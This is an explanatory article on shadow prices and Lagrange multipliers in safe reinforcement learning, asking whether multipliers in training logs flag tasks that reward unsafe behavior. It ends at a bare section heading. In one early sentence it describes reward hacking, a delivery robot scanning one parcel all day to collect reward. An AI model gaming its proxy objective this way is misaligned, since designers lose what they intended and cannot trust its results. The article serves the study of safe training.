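# Shadow prices as early warnings that a task rewards unsafe behavior

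## What a shadow price is and where training produces one

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the goal of training is to maximize it. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions (or, for a chatbot, its answers). In modern systems, this is usually a neural network.

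Designers who also care about safety often keep a second score, the *cost*, which counts unsafe events such as a robot's collisions or a chatbot's harmful answers. They set a *cost limit*, the largest expected cost they will accept, and the algorithm searches for the policy that earns the most reward within that limit. To do this, many algorithms use a number called the *Lagrange multiplier*, which sets how heavily each unit of cost weighs against reward. The algorithm raises the multiplier when the policy's expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Engineers can read its value in the training log.

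Under the right conditions, this number equals the *shadow price* of the cost limit, which is the extra reward the system could earn, per unit of loosening, if the designer loosened the limit slightly. A large shadow price means the system could earn much more reward by being a little less safe. An engineer might therefore be able to learn from a number already in the log, before deployment or an accident, that the task rewards unsafe behavior. There are serious objections to this reading, but they are hard to weigh without knowing what a shadow price is and how an algorithm computes it.

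The reward, cost, cost limit, and training environment that the designer wrote down make up the *specification* of the task. One familiar way a specification goes wrong is *reward hacking*, which Bista (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* as a system optimizing the proxy that someone wrote down and missing what they intended by it. For example, a delivery robot that earns reward for every parcel it scans might learn to scan one parcel all day. A shadow price could most directly reveal a slightly different problem, in which the robot does deliver the parcels, but the quickest route runs through a crowd, so earning more reward also means incurring more cost.

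### Prices without a market

The idea of a shadow price comes from economic planning. At the end of the 1930s, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had to work out how a factory should combine its limited resources to produce as much as possible. As Bentzel recounted in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1975 Nobel prize in economics, Kantorovich solved this problem with a new technique, linear programming, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequality constraints. The calculation also yields a set of numbers that behave like prices.

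Tjalling Koopmans shared that prize, and his lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans, 1975), explains what these numbers measure. Each is a derivative, the rate at which the best attainable result improves as more of a given resource becomes available. If one more hour on a lathe would let the factory make three more panels, a lathe-hour has a shadow price of three panels, even though nobody buys or sells lathe-hours. Kantorovich first called these numbers "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations". The later name fits in that the valuations follow by calculation once the planners have settled the goal and the technology. But they are relative to that goal, so a planner who chose a bad goal would get bad prices even if the calculation were correct.

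Koopmans also notes that in the simplest linear model, no good has a negative price, and any good that the plan doesn't use up has a price of zero. (A factory with idle lathes gains nothing from another lathe.) Both properties carry over to safety limits.

Arrow and Hurwicz (1951), in *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, proposed a procedure for finding the prices and illustrated it with a story about institutions. A central board announces how much society values each activity at the margin. Each activity has a plant manager, who expands it while its value exceeds its cost at current prices and contracts it otherwise. Each product has a price-fixing authority, which raises the price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. Arrow and Hurwicz liked how little each party has to know. The price-fixer needs only the excess demand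 in one market, and the manager needs only the plant's own technology and the posted prices.

Safe training is much like the plant manager's problem. The policy takes the manager's place, the scarce input is the amount of cost the policy is allowed to cause, and the multiplier is the shadow price of that input.

### The constrained problem

Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected cost, and d for the cost limit. The designer wants to

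maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The standard way to handle the limit is to fold it into the objective. The *Lagrangian* does this with a multiplier λ, which may be zero or positive:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

Here λ converts cost into reward. A policy that exceeds the limit loses λ in reward for each unit of excess, and a policy that stays under the limit gains λ for each unit it leaves unused. The problem can be treated as a game in which one player picks the policy to make L large and the other picks λ to make L small. If the policy is over the limit, the second player can lower L without limit by raising λ, so the first player should avoid such a policy. If the policy is under the limit, the second player's best choice is λ = 0, and L is then just the reward. The solution is the point where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

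At that point a condition called *complementary slackness* holds:

λ(C(π) − d) = 0.

One of the two factors has to be zero, so either the policy uses up the whole cost limit or the price is zero. The same rule applied to the idle lathes. A limit is *binding* if loosening it would raise the attainable reward, and *slack* otherwise.

Now let J\*(d) be the highest reward attainable when the limit is d. Plotting J\* against d gives the *return-cost frontier*. A result from optimization theory, the envelope theorem, says that the optimal multiplier is the slope of this curve:

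λ\* = dJ\*/dd.

At the solution, L equals J\*(d) because the penalty term is zero. Loosening d a little shifts the best policy and the best multiplier, but neither shift matters to first order because both were already at their best values, just as a small step near the top of a hill hardly changes one's height. The first-order change in J\*(d) therefore comes only from the term +λd, where d appears directly, and that term grows by λ for each unit of d.

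### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and causes 0.2 collisions per trip on average. The slow route earns 6 and causes none. The designer limits expected collisions to 0.05 per trip.

The best policy mixes the two routes, because always taking the fast one breaks the limit and always taking the slow one leaves the allowance unused. If the robot takes the fast route on a fraction p of its trips, its expected cost is 0.2p, and the limit allows p to be at most 1/4. At p = 1/4, the expected reward is 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 6 = 7.

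Moving one trip from the slow route to the fast one gains 4 units of reward and adds 0.2 expected collisions, so the shadow price is 4/0.2 = 20 units of reward per collision. The slope of the frontier is also 20. If the designer raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.06, the robot can take the fast route on 30% of trips and earn 7.2, which is 0.2 more reward for 0.01 more collisions.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty w from the reward for each collision, but no value of w makes the robot settle on one fast trip in four. A fast trip is now worth 10 − 0.2w and a slow trip is worth 6. With w = 10, the fast route is worth 8, so the robot always takes it and causes 0.2 collisions per trip, four times the limit. With w = 30, the fast route is worth 4, so the robot never takes it and earns 6 per trip when it could average 7 within the limit. The switch happens at w = 20, where the two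 routes are worth the same. Every mixture of them then scores equally well, so the score doesn't favor the one the designer wants.

Fixed weights have a second weakness: an agent may still choose a penalized outcome if it expects enough reward elsewhere. Bista gives the example of a penalty of 100 for a collision. That penalty keeps the delivery robot off the fast route until somebody raises the reward for fast deliveries from 10 to 30. The shadow price then rises to 24/0.2 = 120, which exceeds the penalty, so the robot goes back to the fast route and its collisions. The cost limit would have held through that change, and the price would have risen to match.

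### How an algorithm finds the price

In the robot's case the price takes one line of arithmetic. In a real task nobody knows the frontier in advance, so the algorithm has to feel its way toward the price. The usual rule is *dual ascent*:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size that the engineer chooses. If measured cost exceeds the limit, λ goes up in proportion to the excess. If cost is under the limit, λ goes down, though never below zero. This is the price-fixing authority's rule, with C(π) as demand and d as supply. Uzawa, in *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, analyzed a version in which producers fully re-optimize after each price change, and showed that the price comes as close as one likes to an optimal one if the steps are small enough. That result assumes, among other things, that each price leads to a single best response.

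The robot violates that assumption. Suppose η = 12, λ starts at zero, and the robot picks the best route for the current λ in each round. At first it takes the fast route, where the cost is 0.15 over the limit, so λ rises by 1.8 per round. After twelve rounds λ is 21.6, past the switching point, and the robot changes to the slow route. The cost is now 0.05 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.6 per round, to 21.0, 20.4 and 19.8. At 19.8 the robot switches back to the fast route, one round raises λ to 21.6 again, and the cycle repeats.

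So λ never settles but oscillates around the true price. The robot takes the fast route once in each four-round cycle, which is the right mixture. Arrow and Hurwicz knew that the naive procedure oscillates when everything is linear, and they altered the problem to prevent it. Multipliers behave in more complicated ways when the policy is a neural network that learns gradually.

### What the number can look like

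The price depends on where the designer sets the limit, though perhaps less than one would expect:

| Cost limit (expected collisions per trip) | Share of trips on the fast route | Reward per trip | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 6.2 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 7 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 8 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

Once the limit reaches 0.2, the price is zero, because the robot already takes the fast route on every trip and more collisions would not increase its reward. The task still rewards collisions, since the fast route causes one every five trips and gives the robot 4 extra units of reward per trip. A price of zero means only that loosening the limit further would not increase the reward, and a designer can always produce a zero by setting a loose enough limit.

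Any limit below 0.2 binds, and the price is 20 however strict the limit is. In this example, then, the price depends on how the task trades collisions for reward and not on the designer's strictness, which makes it attractive as a warning. This holds exactly only because there are two routes and the frontier between them is a straight line. Adding a third route that earns 9 with 0.05 expected collisions bends the frontier. The price is then 60 for limits below 0.05 and about 6.7 for limits between 0.05 and 0.2, because the first 0.05 expected collisions add far more reward per collision than the rest. The price also depends on the units, since it is measured in reward per collision. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise it from 20 to 200 without changing the robot or the streets.

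The multiplier can also grow without bound. Suppose the slow route causes 0.06 collisions per trip. Then no mixture of routes gets down to 0.05, and the limit is *infeasible*. Dual ascent keeps raising λ because the collision rate exceeds the limit whatever the robot does. With η = 12, as before, λ climbs by 1.8 per round until it passes the new switching point of about 28.6. The robot then takes the slow route for good, and λ rises by 0.12 per round forever. A hundred rounds after the switch, it stands at 40.8. An engineer who looked at the log then might mistake 40.8 for a high shadow price, although no shadow price exists when the limit is infeasible. The engineer could catch the mistake by checking whether λ is still climbing and the collision rate is stuck above the limit.

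The price also gives little warning before the limit becomes impossible to meet. If the slow route causes 0.04 collisions, the limit of 0.05 is still attainable and the price is 4/0.16 = 25. At 0.049 collisions it is about 26.5. Just above 0.05, there is no finite price. A bound from Uzawa shows why. For any policy strictly under the limit, the price is at most the reward given up by using that policy instead of the best one, divided by the policy's margin of safety. For the original robot, the slow route gives up 1 unit of reward (6 against 7) and has a margin of 0.05, so the bound is 1/0.05 = 20, which happens to equal the price in this case. If no policy is strictly under the limit, there is no margin to divide by and the bound no longer applies.

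That last case is realistic, because a designer may well want no collisions at all. With d = 0 the slow route meets the limit exactly, and no policy can go below it. Every multiplier from 20 upward then supports the right policy, so the optimal multiplier is not unique. Dual ascent with η = 12 would climb in steps of 2.4 to 21.6 and stay there, because zero collisions match the limit exactly and the update no longer changes the multiplier. A larger step size would leave it higher. Something similar happens at the corner of the frontier, where the limit is exactly 0.2 and every multiplier from 0 to 20 is optimal. Bertsekas (2004), in *Lagrange Multipliers with Optimal Sensitivity Properties in Constrained Optimization*, identifies the smallest multiplier as the price, because it gives the rate at which the result improves per unit of violation. That is 20 for a limit of zero and 0 for a limit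 of 0.2, which matches the gain from loosening the limit in each case. However, an algorithm has no particular tendency to stop at the smallest multiplier.

### The standard setting

Real tasks have more steps than a choice between two routes, and the usual framework for them is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds one or more costs. In Bista's formulation, J(π) is the expected sum of γᵗr(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t, where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Each cost has an expected sum of the same form, its own limit, and its own multiplier. A robot with limits on collisions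 and battery use would therefore have two shadow prices, in different units.

The shadow price applies to these limits, which constrain averages. A limit of 0.05 on the expected cost per trip permits an average of one collision every twenty trips. Bista distinguishes such limits from stricter requirements, such as a guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state.

During training, the multiplier λ affects how an algorithm ranks individual actions. The algorithm estimates how far an action's reward and cost differ from the policy's average in the same state, then ranks actions by the reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate. Bista gives the example of a drone that serves as a mobile phone mast, where the cost is slow service to priority users and λ is 4. Flying to a crowded hotspot at high power scores +5.2 on reward and +1.4 on cost, hovering scores +2.8 and +0.2, and moving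 toward the charger scores +0.7 and −0.5. The hotspot ranks first on reward alone. Subtracting four times the cost gives −0.4, +2.0 and +2.7, which reverses the order. Bista therefore calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

The word "price" fits the delivery robot's multiplier because the robot could mix its routes. Suppose it had to use one route for every trip. With a limit of 0.05 it would take the slow one and earn a reward of 6, and loosening the limit to 0.06 or 0.10 would gain it nothing, so the true shadow price would be zero. But the multiplier that solves the Lagrangian problem would still be 20, and the solution would still give a reward of 7. Mathematicians call the difference between 7 and 6 a *duality gap*. Koopmans raised the same difficulty in economics, where production with increasing returns to scale breaks the simple theory and needs quite different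 methods.

This problem does not arise in constrained Markov decision processes when the policy may randomize. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) showed that, for broad classes of these processes, the linear program for the constrained problem has the same value as its dual, the program that yields the multipliers. The result covers policies that can assign any probability to any action in any state. A neural network can represent only some of those policies, so it takes a separate argument to establish whether the multiplier still measures a price for neural networks.

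## The case that the multiplier measures the conflict

Engineers were already training safe systems by dual ascent, but they had no guarantee of how close the results came to the best possible. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved a zero-gap theorem like Altman's, again for policies that may randomize freely, and showed that a flexible enough neural network leaves only a small gap. The diagnostic reading depends on this result because, without a gap, the multiplier at the solution is the slope of the return-cost frontier, so a high value comes from a real conflict between reward and safety in the task.

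### Why mixing policies closes the gap

The result is surprising because the problem isn't convex in the policy, and nonconvex problems often have gaps. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the fast route only by turning left at two junctions in a row, and otherwise takes the slow route. A policy that turns left with probability p at each junction takes the fast route on p² of its trips. Always turning left earns 10 and always turning right earns 6. The policy halfway between them, with p = 1/2, takes the fast route on only a quarter of its trips. It earns 7 instead of the average of 8, so averaging the two policies at each junction doesn't average their results.

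The way around this is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its *occupation measure* is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted share of time that the system spends in state s taking action a. To get the expected reward from ρ, one multiplies each r(s, a) by ρ(s, a), adds up the products, and divides by 1 − γ. The cost works the same way. Both are therefore linear in ρ, even though they are not linear in the policy.

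The set of occupation measures is also convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose occupation measure lies halfway between theirs. In the example, this third policy turns left half the time at the first junction. It always turns left at the second, because only the fast policy reaches that junction. It takes the fast route on half its trips, earns 8, and causes half as many collisions as the fast policy.

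For any two points on the return-cost frontier, some policy attains the point halfway along the straight line between them. The frontier records the best attainable reward, so it can't dip below that line. It is therefore concave, which means it may flatten as the limit loosens but never gets steeper. A standard result in convex analysis then closes the gap, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under the limit (*Slater's condition*). A limit of zero collisions breaks Slater's condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a finite price there, although the delivery robot had one.

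Concavity also makes the price informative about large changes to the limit. For a change Δ of any size,

J\*(d + Δ) ≤ J\*(d) + λ\*Δ.

With a concave frontier, a price of zero means that no amount of loosening will raise the reward. That safeguard was missing when the robot had to use one route for every trip. Loosening the limit from 0.05 to 0.10 gained nothing, but loosening it to 0.2 gained 4, and an engineer who looked only at the slope would have missed that jump.

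A high price is weaker evidence, because the inequality only gives a ceiling on the gain. In the version of the robot's task with a third route, the price is 60 for limits below 0.05. At a limit of 0.04, the ceiling on the gain from loosening the limit to 0.2 is 60 × 0.16 = 9.6 units of reward. The actual gain is 1.6, because the frontier flattens at 0.05. The high price shows that a small increase in risk adds reward at a high rate, but not how far that rate continues.

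### When the policy is a neural network

A neural network can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues asked how much this costs. They call a network *ε-universal* if, for any policy, some setting of its parameters gives action probabilities that differ from that policy's by at most ε in total in every state. Small errors could in principle pile up over a long task, but they showed that the occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With one cost limit, the value of the dual problem then falls short of the best attainable reward by at most

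(Bᵣ + λ_ε B_c) ε/(1 − γ),

where Bᵣ and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost in a single step, and λ_ε is the price at a slightly tighter limit.

This bound grows with the price. Suppose reward and cost never exceed 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so that no policy can collect more than 100 in total. With ε = 0.001 and a price of 20, the shortfall is at most 21 × 0.1 = 2.1. With a price of 500, it could be as much as 50.1, about half of the maximum total. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the price is highest, which is where someone looking for a warning would most want to rely on it. The bound also applies to reward, while the price is a slope, and two curves can be close together but have different slopes at the same point.

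Paternain and colleagues concede that most policies people train are not universal in this sense. The network usually outputs only the mean of a probability distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. The proof depends on mixing, but a robot that draws its steering angle from a bell curve can't split its trips between a route to the left of a building and a route to the right, because the average of the two angles points at the wall.

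Their experiment shows the same dependence on the policy. An agent on a grid had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shorter path used the unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. When an exact solver found the best policy for each value of the multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When the agent took only one learning step per update of the multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly. The gap widened when the policy had to treat blocks of neighboring squares alike, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn the task.

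### The price as a measure of difficulty

Later work treats the multiplier much more like a diagnosis. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) required more than a limit on average cost. The system had to stay in a safe set for its whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Standard algorithms can't optimize this directly, so engineers often use a substitute, which limits the average share of unsafe steps to δ/(T + 1) for a run of T + 1 steps. A policy that meets the substitute has at most δ unsafe steps per run on average, so the chance of any unsafe step is at most δ. But the substitute is stricter than necessary, because a run with ten unsafe steps counts ten times as much as a run with one.

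Chen and colleagues used the multiplier to bound how much reward this strictness can waste. Any policy that meets the original requirement has an average share of unsafe steps no greater than δ, so loosening the substitute's limit from δ/(T + 1) to δ would admit every such policy. This raises the limit by δT/(T + 1), and by concavity the reward can rise by at most the multiplier times that amount. If the multiplier is small, the substitute is nearly as good as the original. They therefore describe the multiplier as a measurement of how hard the constraint is to satisfy.

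Here, a constraint is "hard" to the extent that satisfying it means giving up reward. The shadow price measures this loss, which is what someone checking a specification wants to know. A constraint might take great skill to satisfy and still have a shadow price of zero, if a skillful policy gives up no reward by satisfying it.

However, experiments by Chen and colleagues give reason for caution. In one task, an agent had to cross a square arena with five obstacles and keep at least 95% of its runs free of collisions. They trained it with two different methods of estimating how changes to the policy affect safety. Both versions earned about the same reward and approached the required level of safety, but the multiplier, averaged over training, settled near 20 with one method and near 10 with the other. Both values could be correct if the frontier has a corner at that limit, but the experiment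 doesn't establish that it does. An engineer with only one of the two training logs would have no reason to suspect that the other method gives a different value.

The second reason comes from a comparison with a less flexible policy. Chen and colleagues replaced a policy built from 441 basis functions with one that had only 16 trainable parameters, and found that it needed a higher multiplier to reach a given level of safety. They attribute the difference to the policy's limited flexibility, but they also changed the obstacles and extended the run from 20 steps to 100, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. If they are right, the multiplier measures how hard the constraint is for a particular learner. A clumsy robot would then have a higher multiplier than an agile one on the same streets, and a better network might lower it without any change to the reward.

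### A multiplier for every state

An engineer repairing a specification needs to know where the conflict lies, but a single multiplier gives only one value for the whole task. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) gave every starting state its own limit and its own multiplier. They objected that a limit on average cost allows some states to be unsafe if others compensate, and that the engineer can't tell which states are unsafe.

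Ma and colleagues also pointed out that from some states, no policy can meet the safety limit. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If an obstacle is 30 meters ahead, no policy can avoid the collision by braking. They call such a state infeasible, and their algorithm looks for a policy that keeps expected future cost within the limit from every state where this is possible.

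Since there are infinitely many states, a neural network takes the state as its input and outputs the multiplier λ(s). Training applies dual ascent state by state, comparing the predicted future cost from each state with the limit. The multiplier should then end up in one of three conditions:

| Multiplier at a state | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Zero | Safe with room to spare |
| Positive and finite | On the boundary: the limit binds, and the policy would earn more if it could exceed it |
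| Growing without bound | Infeasible: no policy can meet the limit from this state |

The table follows from whether any policy can meet the limit in a given state. Where one can, complementary slackness applies to each state separately, so either the multiplier is zero or the policy uses up the whole limit there. Where none can, the cost is over the limit under every policy, so the multiplier rises for as long as training continues, as it did for the robot whose slow route caused too many collisions.

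If the table holds, it would be a good diagnostic tool. A large but finite multiplier would point to a place where the task rewards the system for pressing against the limit. A multiplier that grew without bound would mean that the limit could not be met there, whatever the reward. But Ma and colleagues simply assume in a footnote that there is no duality gap. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues covers a finite number of limits, while this method imposes one for every starting state.

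Ma and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks, Point-Button and Car-Goal, in which a robot collects rewards in an arena with obstacles. The limit allowed unsafe actions on 10% of steps, and an episode counted as dangerous if it exceeded this limit. They compared the algorithm with CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, and PPO-Lagrangian, three established algorithms that limit only the average.

| | Feasible Actor-Critic | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
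|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button: dangerous episodes in 100 tests | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Point-Button: unsafe actions | 6.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Point-Button: reward | 17.1 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Car-Goal: dangerous episodes in 100 tests | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |
| Car-Goal: unsafe actions | 6.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Car-Goal: reward | 7.5 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 |

Part of the large drop in dangerous episodes comes from Feasible Actor-Critic being more cautious overall. It kept its average near 6% and earned the least reward on both tasks. An algorithm that holds its average near 10% will tend to exceed 10% in about half of its episodes, so a fairer comparison would have given the other algorithms a stricter limit. These results show that per-state multipliers can train a cautious policy, but a multiplier can do that without being an accurate reading of each state.

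There is much less evidence that the multiplier is accurate. Ma and colleagues showed three moments from one selected episode of each task. Because a computer can't output infinity, they treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite, a threshold they set by hand from the scale of the reward and cost estimates. In the Point-Button episode, the multiplier passed 2 when moving blocks hemmed the robot in, and the robot turned and waited. After the blocks moved away, the multiplier fell to a finite value while the robot skirted some obstacles, then reached zero when the robot had a clear path to the goal.

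The table predicts this pattern, but two chosen episodes can't establish how often the multiplier is right. Ma and colleagues don't report what share of infeasible states the threshold catches or what share of its alarms are false. Even the Point-Button episode is ambiguous. The robot waited and the way cleared, which could mean that the state was infeasible and the robot got lucky, or that the state was feasible all along.

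They give a good reason for using the multiplier instead of the predicted cost alone. A high predicted cost shows that the current policy will break the limit, but not whether a better policy could avoid doing so. The multiplier builds up over training, so it should separate violations that persist from those that the policy learns to fix. But this buildup also makes any threshold arbitrary, because in an infeasible state the multiplier's final value depends on the length of training and the step size. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) reused the three-way table for highway driving in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, and they too had to choose a threshold for "infinite".

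Newer work has focused on making multiplier networks train more stably. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, identify two ways such a network can assign the wrong multipliers. A high multiplier at a hazard can raise the multipliers of safe states nearby, and as the policy changes, the network can lose a multiplier that a dangerous state still needs. At each update, their method computes a target multiplier for every sampled state and trains the network to match these targets. It also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

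Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with heat maps of the multiplier at different speeds. As the robot goes faster, the zone of high multipliers around an obstacle widens, as expected from the longer braking distance. Inside the obstacle the multipliers fall, because a faster robot leaves it sooner. This is a clear improvement on the network from Feasible Actor-Critic, which gave almost uniformly high values at high speed, and it suggests that the multipliers track something physical. Zhang and colleagues call them "well-calibrated", which is a claim about how often readings turn out to be right, but they too give no error rates.

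Their proof that the multipliers converge also assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy. The robot with two junctions shows how easily that assumption fails. Paternain and colleagues avoided the assumption by switching to occupation measures, but Zhang and colleagues say this step is difficult to extend to infinitely many limits. Their theory also uses deterministic policies, which can't choose randomly between two routes. The theoretical support for reading multipliers as prices is therefore much weaker for single states than for a whole task.

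### A multiplier for every training example

Supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples, offers a more direct way to look for mistakes in a specification because the designer's instructions are largely the data. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) train a model to minimize its average error while keeping the error on every data point under a limit, so each data point has its own multiplier.

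A small problem, adapted from one of theirs, shows why this might expose bad data. A workshop wants a standard load θ as close as possible to 1 tonne, so it minimizes the loss (θ − 1)², but θ must not exceed the recorded strength of any of its ropes. The recorded strengths are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.06 tonnes, and the last is a typing error for 0.6. The best permitted load is therefore 0.06 tonnes. Loosening the last rope's limit would reduce the loss at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.06) = 1.88 per tonne, while loosening any other limit would change nothing. Only the mistyped record has a nonzero shadow price, so an inspector who sorted the records by price, highest first, would find it immediately.

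But if the rope really is that weak, its record still has a multiplier of 1.88 and is the most important one in the file. The multiplier identifies the example that is limiting the result, but someone has to test the rope to find out whether that example is wrong.

Rarity can also raise a multiplier. In *Everywhere Learning*, the multiplier at a data point is the sensitivity of the best result to that point's limit, divided by how likely the point is to appear in the data, so a rare example can have a high multiplier even if its influence is modest. Boero and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a given coding problem. The problems came from two collections, and those from the smaller one, HumanEval, got higher multipliers. Boero and colleagues attributed this to scarcity, not to faults in the examples. When they capped the multipliers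 during training, accuracy on HumanEval improved by 10.0% relative to ordinary training, while accuracy on the larger collection fell by only 0.7%. An engineer who had deleted the high-multiplier examples as suspect would have lost many of the examples on which the model most needed to improve.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies per-example limits to the fine-tuning of small language models. In its safety task, the model must stay close to a helpful but unsafe *reference model*, the model from which training starts. It must also refuse every harmful prompt with at least a certain probability, and every harmless prompt with at most a certain probability. Suppose two annotators label the same prompt differently, one as harmful and the other as harmless. If the minimum refusal probability for harmful prompts is higher than the maximum for harmless ones, no model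 can satisfy both limits. Under plain dual ascent, at least one of the two multipliers would then keep rising, which is also the sign of an infeasible state in a robot's task.

Hounie and colleagues expected outliers and unreasonable limits, and their method can relax individual limits to cope with them. It reduced the worst violations on all three of their tasks, but they did not test whether the multipliers identify faulty examples. They also warn that for a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, the policy corresponding to the optimal multipliers may be unrelated to the solution of the constrained problem. They add a quadratic penalty partly for this reason. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) takes a similar view of training on finite samples, where strong duality cannot generally be expected for a nonconvex problem.

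A multiplier attached to a training example can't be used for examples that arrive later. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) therefore train a function that computes the multiplier from the example itself, much as Feasible Actor-Critic computes it from the state. They prove that these learned multipliers can still be read approximately as shadow prices: loosening the limits can reduce the best attainable loss by at most the average of multiplier times loosening, plus an error term. The error shrinks with more data, a more flexible model, and a multiplier function closer to the optimal one. In principle, an engineer could use such a function to screen new examples before adding them to the training set.

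A high multiplier can count in an example's favor. *A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (2022) uses multipliers to measure how informative examples are and choose which ones are worth the expense of labeling. Engineers might therefore treat a high multiplier as a reason either to discard an example or to look for more like it.

To test how well multipliers separate faulty examples from informative ones, a researcher could corrupt, say, 5% of the labels in a clean dataset, train a model with a limit on every example, and count how many of the corrupted labels are among the highest multipliers. The researcher would also need to count false alarms, because rare and difficult examples with correct labels would tend to have high multipliers too. No published study appears to have done this, although it would be the closest test yet of whether multipliers can detect errors in a specification.

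## What sweeping the penalty shows about real tasks

The most direct way to measure the shadow price is to map the return-cost frontier without using the multiplier. An engineer picks a fixed penalty weight w, trains a policy to maximize J(π) − wC(π), and plots the policy's return and cost. Repeating this for many weights (a *sweep*) gives a cloud of points whose upper edge approximates the frontier. The slope of that edge at the cost limit is the shadow price.

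In theory, each weight also equals the slope of the frontier at the point that weight produces. Policies with the same score J − wC lie on a line of slope w, and the best policy lies on the highest such line that touches the frontier. No weight makes the delivery robot settle at its limit, but the line joining the points for its two routes has a slope of 20, so the sweep still finds the shadow price.

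The multiplier and the slope agree on a problem small enough to solve exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of an operator who may replace engines on at most 20% of steps, with later steps counting for less. The multiplier at the solution is 6.0909, and so is the slope found by moving the limit slightly up and down and solving again. Problems that involve simulated robots and neural network policies can't be solved exactly, so their frontiers have to come from training runs.

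### Eight tasks and three shapes

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran such a sweep on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robots. In four, a small robot on a flat floor has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a robot with legs has to move forward as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. For each task they trained policies with 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each weight. Including 480 runs that compared ways of setting the multiplier, the 2,480 runs took about 57,000 hours of processor-core time.

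In Point-Circle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat. In Point-Button, it is roughly straight. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

In Point-Circle, an engineer would therefore find a high shadow price with a limit of 10 and one near zero with a limit of 150, for the same robot and reward. The suite's usual limit is 25, just past the bend, so a slightly stricter limit would give a much higher price. For this reason, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or more limits, such as 20 and 150 for Point-Circle. The choice of limit matters less in Point-Button, where the price is about the same at every limit, as it was for the delivery robot.

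Perfect training should not produce a curve shaped like Hopper's, because a frontier that allows mixing policies never gets steeper as the cost limit loosens. Mixing a policy that costs 25 with one that costs 400 would beat the flat stretch, so the price at a limit of 200 is higher than the measured curve suggests. A perfect sweep also could not land in the dip, because at any penalty weight, one of those two policies scores at least as well as any policy in the dip. Either training fell short of the best policies there, or the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied to noisy results distorted the curve.

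They also warn that a steep slope shows a restrictive limit, not a task that is hard to learn.

One detail of their method makes it essential to read the slope from the plot and not from the weight. They rescaled the two training signals so that reward and cost pull equally hard on the policy when the weight is 1. The effective penalty is then the weight times a ratio that differs between tasks and changes during training. In Point-Goal, the weights 4.67 and 2.31 gave costs of 8.5 and 25.5 and returns of 5.8 and 23.8, a slope of about 1.1. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the weights 1.19 and 0.53 gave costs of 3 and 410 and returns of 2,669 and 4,334, a slope of about 4.1. The task with the smaller weights has the steeper slope. (The two slopes aren't directly comparable either, because the tasks measure reward on different scales.)

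### How much of the slope belongs to the learner

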